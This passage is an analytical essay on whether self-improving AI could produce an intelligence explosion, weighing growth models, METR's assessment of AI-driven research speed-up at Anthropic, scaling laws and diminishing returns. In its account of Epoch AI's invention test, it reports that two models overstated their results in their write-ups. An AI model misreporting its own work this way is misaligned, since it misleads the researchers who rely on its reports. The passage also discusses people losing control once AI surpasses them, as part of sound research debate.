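Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on a circuit rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A defender can correctly reply that a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so the objection depends on the scale. But this doesn't establish proportionality,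 because anyone who picks a scale on which intelligence has grown exponentially must also show that the ability to design AI grew as fast on that scale.

His remaining objections are about what could slow the loop down. A process can't run faster than its slowest part. If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and people did the other 10% at the old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Chip factories have also become enormously expensive, and transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms. The usual replies are that a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic in itself, that later systems might take over some of the remaining 10%, and that better software can get more out of existing chips. These replies make a period of fast growth more plausible, but they don't remove the bottleneck.

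Thorstad thinks that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, which should start with a very low probability. A commenter on the summary disagreed, citing Roodman's work on the world economy, and argued that if growth has been hyperbolic for thousands of years, its continuation would not be extraordinary. But world output has not followed that pattern since the 1960s, so the commenter's argument works only if AI restores the old feedback between output and ideas, which is the point in dispute.

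The same commenter made a better point about ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad expects even a small decline in research productivity to compound over many cycles, as in the example that stalls at 2.65. The commenter replied that progress can still speed up if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Each doubling of ability would take more work than the last, but the number of AI researchers would have grown by more than the work required.

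### Walsh on learning to learn

Walsh (2016), an Australian AI researcher, accepted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that AI would probably surpass people, and expected this within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow. One of his strongest arguments, in his view, was that doing a task well differs from being able to improve how one learns. People find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come slowly, from people rather than from deep-learning systems.

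This was a fair description of the field at the time, and it gave reason to doubt Chalmers's second premise, which assumes that engineers will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. The description is less accurate now. Ord lists early cases in which AI found a better way to multiply matrices and better methods for training neural networks, and ran experiments to improve other AI systems. Though partial, these are contributions to the learning process itself.

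Walsh also questioned why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and a machine could pass it without anything special happening. A defender can answer that the threshold is the ability to do AI research, which people have. Walsh anticipated this answer and called it circular, because nobody yet knows that human ability is enough to start a runaway process. His objection is sound against a purely logical argument, but it doesn't rule out evidence that the process has begun.

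Walsh illustrated diminishing returns with a system whose gains halve with each generation. If it first improves by 50% of its original level, then by 25%, then by 12.5%, and so on, it can improve forever but never more than double. The arithmetic is correct, but diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. If the gains instead shrink as 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on (half of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4), their sum has no limit, although it grows very slowly.

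Problems could also get harder as AI improves, offsetting its gains. Walsh cites Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that researchers need more specialised knowledge the further they go in understanding the mind, an effect he called the "complexity brake". For some mathematical problems, the effect can be calculated exactly. If solving a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more part in the same time. Walsh grants that shortcuts often work well in practice, but he expects some problems to be hard even to approximate well.

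### When the loop speeds up

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom modeled the speed at which intelligence rises as the effort put into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed of growth is proportional to I², and intelligence in the model reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad replies that the past fifty years suggest recalcitrance is rising.

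Economists have a formula that allows for both effects. Ord starts from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is research labour and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers try the same ideas or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, percentage growth keeps falling, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth.

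In Jones's model, a growing population supplies more researchers. AI could supply them differently. Let A now be the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people, and let C be the computing power they run on. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = CA.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

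Efficiency now appears on the right with the exponent 1 + λ − β. If C stays constant, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

The value of λ matters a lot when the workforce grows quickly. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, thinks perhaps only dozens of top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today. Companies could run millions of AI copies at that level. Going from 50 researchers to a million, a 20,000-fold increase, would make progress about 140 times as fast at first if λ is 0.5, but only about 20 times as fast if λ is 0.3. Copies of one model may well produce the same ideas, which would make λ lower than it is for people.

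Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β because it is easier to estimate from past data than the two exponents separately. In a field where research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, the ratio is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this ratio r, while Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ, so an r of 1.4 under one definition can't be used in the other's equation.

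In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of measuring these returns. They estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. Eth and Davidson judged that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

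The table converts these ratios to Ord's exponent. It assumes that β is 0.25, since the ratio alone doesn't determine the exponent.

| Ratio λ/β | Where it comes from | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.85 | 11% longer |
| 0.8 | Stockfish | 0.95 | 4% longer |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden, central value | 1.05 | 3% shorter |
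| 1.4 | Computer vision | 1.10 | 7% shorter |
| 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, high end | 1.65 | 36% shorter |

If the first doubling takes six months, the model reaches infinity after nearly 15 years at the central value, after about 16 months at the high end, and never at the low end. The dates also depend on β. With β at 0.5, the central ratio of 1.2 makes each doubling 7% shorter than the last, and the model reaches infinity in seven and a half years instead of nearly 15. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the loop would speed up at all, and its pace is even less certain.

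### Scarce computing power

The derivation assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple rule in which labour and experiments matter equally. Research output equals the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If computing stays fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Under this rule, scarce computing slows progress but sets no maximum speed.

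Under this rule, if the supply of experiments is fixed, the exponent on labour is λ/2, so the loop speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. The estimated ratio of λ to β for computer vision is 1.4, which would meet the original condition but not this one.

Defenders such as Eth and Davidson reasonably reply that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A, as the number of researchers does, the full λ and the original condition apply again. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Researchers who have to test ideas at the scale of the best current systems may gain few extra experiments, because those systems keep growing.

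Labour and computing might also be poor substitutes, and then fixed computing would impose a real speed limit. The table compares Cobb-Douglas with two rules that assume poor substitution. All three give labour and computing equal weight, and the number in brackets is economists' measure of how easily one replaces the other.

| Rule | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Research speed with unlimited labour |
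|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (0) | 3.2 times | Unlimited |
| Slightly harder to substitute (−0.2) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Much harder to substitute (−1) | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The first two rules give nearly the same result for a tenfold increase in labour, though only one of them has a ceiling. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily labour can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that it could do so readily, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that it could hardly do so at all. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to choose between the two models.

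### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's study, from mid-August to late October 2026, of how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who quotes the assessment at length.

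METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

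The comparison is in points on an index, so it inherits the problem of units that Lewis described.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called the figure uncertain. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

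Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

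Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports an objection from Ord to the public part of the evidence. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which may have caused a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was just the main part Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

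The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's recent speed-up may come from reasoning training, which benefited OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from AI doing research. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI doing research, since coding agents were still weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes this explanation more credible. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others.

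METR considered such causes. According to Rodriguez, it thought that they had played a large part in late 2025 but that they could not explain why the faster pace had lasted. This reply is weak on the public data, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. If the faster pace came from a new kind of training, progress should continue along a steeper but straight line, whereas a loop in which λ exceeds β should make the line keep getting steeper. A year of scores that includes three unreleased models is too little to tell which is happening.

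### How much the researchers gained

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that if AI doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under the square-root rule, this takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the researchers would by now need to be about ten times as productive.

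Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, people who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Such estimates deserve caution, because people find it hard to judge how long work would have taken under other conditions. A survey at OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, agents make each person's work worth only about 1.7 times as much. The companies, models and questions differ, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even in a survey, but 1.7 is far below 12. Under Cotra's rule, a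 labour gain of 1.7 times would make research on algorithms only 1.3 times as fast.

People are also still involved in improving AI. CNA reports that METR found most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

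### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the harder task of inventing a training method without human help (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to find their own method that improved performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention they had never seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

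OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether AI can invent such a method.

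This result supports Walsh's distinction between performing a task and improving the way a system learns. But the test was small, with only one target method, and the researchers who invented that method had chosen their own problem and published because the method worked. A typical human team given the same assignment might also have fallen short.

The result is compatible with METR's. An assistant that writes code, runs experiments and tries ten of a researcher's ideas in an afternoon can double a laboratory's pace without inventing anything important. With such an assistant, people still choose the directions and recognise the good results. As AI takes over the rest, this work becomes the slowest part, which is the bottleneck Thorstad described. Mowshowitz quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months. METR added that its view of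 the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### How far a working loop would go

Some readers of METR's findings extended them into a series. Rodriguez suggests that if two years of progress now take one year, the same amount could later take six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is Solomonoff's series again, and it adds up to two years. By Ord's theorem, progress would reach infinity only if the time for a full cycle of improvement also shrank toward zero.

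Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express. A new model every month or two is fast, but outsiders can't calculate from these dates how long a model takes to contribute to a later one. Work on one model can begin before the last is finished, so a model may not contribute much until two or three models later.

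The growth equation does not show where the process would stop. In Jones's formula, ideas get harder to find by the same proportion with every doubling of A, however large A becomes, so diminishing returns can slow growth but never end it. Ord points out that this results from the formula's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations level off easily. An estimate of λ greater than β, taken from a few decades of software, describes returns only over the range that researchers have covered, so it does not show what returns would be a billion times further on.

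Ord also gives reasons why AI might level off well before it reaches the limits of physics. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and ability may stall where computers can't check the answers. Some knowledge is missing from the training data because nobody has written it down, or because it can't easily be put into words. The first systems in the self-improvement loop might also have weaknesses that they can't correct in their successors.

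Davidson and Houlden built a ceiling into their model, so its forecasts are finite. They gave about a 60% chance that a feedback loop in software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Either change would be extraordinary, and knowing that growth can't be infinite would be little help in preparing for it.

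Another commenter on the summary of Thorstad's paper saw no reason an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. Thorstad replied that a short burst of accelerating growth would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter answered that the break would come once people were no longer the most intelligent agents or in control of their own fate. Who is right depends on how much ability a short burst would add, which in turn depends on the level at which growth starts, how fast it is and the level at which it stops.

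A working self-improvement loop would therefore supply the cause that the second premise lacked, as long as the returns hold up. Growth would reach a limit sooner, but the limit itself would not change. If AI permanently doubled the pace at which computing improves, the world's AI chips would match Lloyd's one-kilogram computer in about 2120 instead of 2213.

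## Whether more information brings knowledge in proportion

Self-improving AI might keep computing growing for much longer, but the argument also needs its fourth premise, that knowledge grows in proportion to information. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected this in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He argued that a new item of information adds less knowledge the more we already have, as the thousandth book on a subject teaches a reader far less than the tenth. In his law of logarithmic returns, the gain is inversely proportional to the existing stock:

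dK/dI = c/I,

where I is information, K is knowledge and c is a constant. The solution is K = c ln I plus a constant, so every doubling of information adds the same amount of knowledge. If information grows exponentially, knowledge grows in a straight line. Rescher (2006), in *Epistemetrics*, named the law after the historian Edward Gibbon and followed it with a chapter on Adams's thesis of exponential growth.

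By IDC's count, the world created or copied about 218 zettabytes of data in 2025. Suppose that each tenfold increase in data adds one unit of knowledge. If data doubled every two and a half years, it would grow a thousandfold every 25 years, adding three units of knowledge each time. Whether three units is a lot depends on the starting level, which this assumption doesn't specify. If knowledge is the base-10 logarithm of the data in bits, it starts at 24.2 and rises by 12% in the first 25 years. If the data is measured in zettabytes instead, knowledge starts at 2.3 and rises by 128%.

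Rescher's explanation was that scientists explore nature with ever more expensive equipment. Once they have discovered most of what they can at one level of energy, temperature or resolution, they have to build more powerful instruments to reach the next.

### How Rescher counted knowledge

Rescher used "knowledge" to mean important findings rather than routine ones. He supposed that if scientists produce N findings, about N^λ of them reach a given standard of quality, with a smaller λ for a higher standard. The number of first-rate findings grows only as the logarithm of N. The last column of the table assumes that N doubles every 14 years, the rate Bornmann and colleagues found for scientific papers.

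| Standard | Number of findings | If N is 1 million | If N is 2 million | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine or better | N | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 14 years |
| Significant | N^(3/4) | 31,600 | 53,200 | 19 years |
| Important | N^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1,414 | 28 years |
| Very important | N^(1/4) | 32 | 38 | 56 years |
| First-rate | log₁₀ N | 6.0 | 6.3 | Gets longer each time |

Only the number of first-rate findings grows linearly. The number of important findings still grows exponentially, but at half the rate of papers, much as Price thought that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists. So whether knowledge grows exponentially or linearly depends on how high we set the standard, but above the routine level it never grows in proportion to the number of findings.

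Rescher's evidence was that scientific effort had grown exponentially for centuries while great discoveries seemed to arrive at a fairly steady rate. Counts of great discoveries have the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones. A textbook has room for only so many discoveries per decade, so its author may list a steady number however many are made. Counts of publications depend less on such choices, and *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* uses them to test the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data supported Rescher except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law fitted better. Young fields therefore seem to give better returns than old ones, but it is unclear how much new fields could offset the decline.

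The law also changes the outcome of Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing. Let I be all the computation performed so far, and let knowledge be W = ln I. If computing power is proportional to W, as Kurzweil assumed, then dI/dt = ln I, with the constants set to 1. Knowledge reaches about 9 after 1,000 units of time and only about 17 after a million, so growth is no longer explosive. But if each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so that computing power is e^W, which equals I, then dI/dt = I and growth is exponential again. Technology can therefore grow exponentially even if knowledge grows only as the logarithm of computation, provided that each advance multiplies computing power.

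### What more research buys

Each generation of research has multiplied the number of transistors on a computer chip, which seems to fit the second version. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, found that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity would stay constant if a fixed team could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They found that it fell in nearly everything they examined.

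| Result | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Density of transistors on chips | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970 to 2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |

The corn figures count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on protecting crops, effort rose about fivefold and research productivity fell by a factor of twelve. Cotton was an exception; its research productivity rose on this broader count.

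The main objection is to the benchmark, which assumes that a fixed number of researchers should produce a fixed percentage of growth. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why anyone should expect this. For chips, the result depends on this choice of benchmark. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number added 2,300 more. By 2014, a doubling added several billion. If we count transistors added instead of doublings, each researcher achieved roughly 100,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971.

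Crops and medicine are less open to this objection, because bushels and years of life are natural units. Corn yields nearly doubled while their percentage growth rate roughly halved, so the yearly gain in bushels per acre was about the same at the end as at the start. By the end, researchers were putting in five to 23 times the effort for that gain, as Rescher's law would suggest. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. For each trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

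Some of the decline may come from crowding, as when several teams pursue the same drug, rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. Research also has benefits that these measures miss. Chip engineers spent much of their effort on saving power, and a cancer drug can improve patients' lives without lengthening them. These objections reduce the size of the decline, but a twentyfold rise in effort is a lot to explain this way.

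Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that logarithmic returns should appear wherever people work on many unrelated problems, and cited data on drug approvals and other fields. Suppose that as many problems take between one and ten years of work as take between ten and a hundred, and so on. Every tenfold increase in effort then solves about the same number of further problems. This pattern depends on each problem's difficulty staying the same. A discovery that made a whole class of problems a hundred times easier would let researchers solve many of them at once.

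### Ten times the computing

Thorstad's evidence for his claim that exponential growth in hardware brings only linear gains comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). They collected records of computing power and performance in five fields and estimated how performance changed when computing power grew tenfold.

| Field | Average gain from ten times the computing |
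|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | A third of a degree more accurate |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

Differences in computing explained between 49% and 94% of the differences in performance.

Chess shows how such diminishing returns can arise. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Each further turn requires ten times as much computing, so search depth grows only as the logarithm of the computing used.

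Measured in odds of winning rather than Elo points, the gain in chess is exponential but still less than proportional to the growth in computing. A tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four, so playing strength doubles about 60% as often as computing does.

BP's gains cannot stay linear for long, because two such increases would take the success rate from 14% to 100%. Oil also became harder to find, which lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points a year at a given level of computing. At these rates, BP had to double its computing every eleven months just to keep its success rate steady.

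Better methods can replace much of the need for more computing. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, while Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. In a biennial protein-folding contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 points on the hardest proteins in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. At 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing, the same gain from computing alone would have required a more than 10,000-fold increase.

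### Scaling laws

In AI, diminishing returns are regular enough that developers use them for planning. Most large language models are first pretrained to predict the next token of a text, and their loss measures how badly they do this. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.1, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

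In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the resources that go into training. With D for the amount of data and C for computing,

loss ∝ D^(−0.095) and loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

as long as nothing else holds the model back. Ten times the data cuts the loss by a fifth, and halving it takes about 1,500 times the data. Ten times the computing cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

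In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann added a minimum to the equation for a language model's prediction error, because nobody can predict everything a writer will say next. By the team's estimate, using ten times the data and a model ten times as large, which takes a hundred times the computing, roughly halves the gap between the model's error and that minimum. Halving the gap again takes another hundredfold increase in computing.

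A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could reason usefully step by step. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown minimum, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence.

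If Pachocki is right, ability could show increasing returns even while loss shows diminishing returns. This is hard to check because nobody has a scale that measures ability in equal units. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives his comparison of three OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had one of 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

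### A faster fall in 2026

Under scaling laws, loss should fall more and more slowly unless computing grows faster or methods improve. OpenAI's figures instead show loss falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

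Several explanations do not assume that the returns to computing changed. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing at once. The first part of this argument has some independent support. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-5 had used less computing for pretraining than the model before it, partly because chips were scarce and partly because developers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

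On this account, the slow years were as unusual as the fast one. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the slow rate but well under half the fast one. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

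The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of measurement. Ord raises this worry, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and because the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The token change came almost two years before the bend, so it could have distorted the slow part but could hardly have caused the fast one. The simplest reading is that loss really did fall faster in 2026, but a few months of data cannot show whether that will continue.

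Better algorithms are the main reason returns need not follow a fixed curve. A scaling law describes one method of training, and a better method shifts the whole curve. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years, although he still called computing perhaps the most important resource. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Transformer reported that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of growth.

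Estimates of how fast this progress is happening vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same chips would do the work of nearly 8,000 times as many after five years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, or roughly tenfold in five years. The estimates may differ partly because some improvements work only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computing in a small training run and three-quarters in a run 100,000 times as large, so tests on small models would miss most of its benefit.

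Algorithmic progress does not refute Rescher. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, developers' effective input grows faster, but each tenfold increase in that input could still add about the same amount of knowledge. However, algorithmic progress does break the link between information and knowledge that the fourth premise assumes, because a better algorithm learns more from the same data.

### The proofs of 2026

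Mathematics needs no new data from the world. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

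Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Nobody had collected new facts about prime numbers in the meantime. In mathematics, the axioms already fix everything that follows from them, so a better reasoner can discover more from the same starting point. Failed attempts use only computing time, and a computer can check a finished proof without waiting for events in the world. Knowledge that needs only thought can therefore grow much faster than the information behind it, at least for a while.

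It is less clear whether this growth can continue at that speed. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it was given. These were probably the easier ones for AI, and they had piled up over decades. If the difficulty of the rest is spread as Cotton-Barratt supposed, AI will solve a similar number with each further tenfold increase in ability, and the burst will settle into steady progress. New methods of proof could prevent this by making many hard problems easier at once, as they have before in mathematics.

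A certified proof also provides only part of what mathematicians mean by knowledge. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, declared that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A person can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without grasping why, and nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines. But a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first proof. AI may shorten and explain proofs as well as find them, which could narrow the gap between proof and understanding.

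Pachocki thinks research on AI itself could see a similar avalanche as early as 2027. He concedes that the field "relies more on experimentation" than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Leading models failed Epoch AI's test of invention, which is evidence against this. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) combines labour and computing much as Cotra does. The paper allows for Anthropic's growing supply of research computing and estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

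### How much evidence a strong reasoner needs

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster does not replace the tests. He added that reading the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient, because "big data is still finite data". Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, had made a similar argument in a 2008 essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. Kelly argued that an AI, however clever, would still need time to run experiments on living cells and bodies. Simulations could speed up some of this work, but only after someone had tested them against real cells and bodies.

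Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thinks people greatly overestimate how much evidence a mind needs. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he tells a story about a civilisation far cleverer than ours that receives a few images from another universe. Its scientists spend many years on each image and work out the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

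The argument behind the story comes from probability theory. One bit of evidence can at best halve the number of hypotheses that remain, so 30 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and 100 are enough for one out of 10³⁰. A single webcam image contains millions of bits. Human scientists use only a tiny part of the evidence they have, so a better reasoner could learn far more without new experiments.

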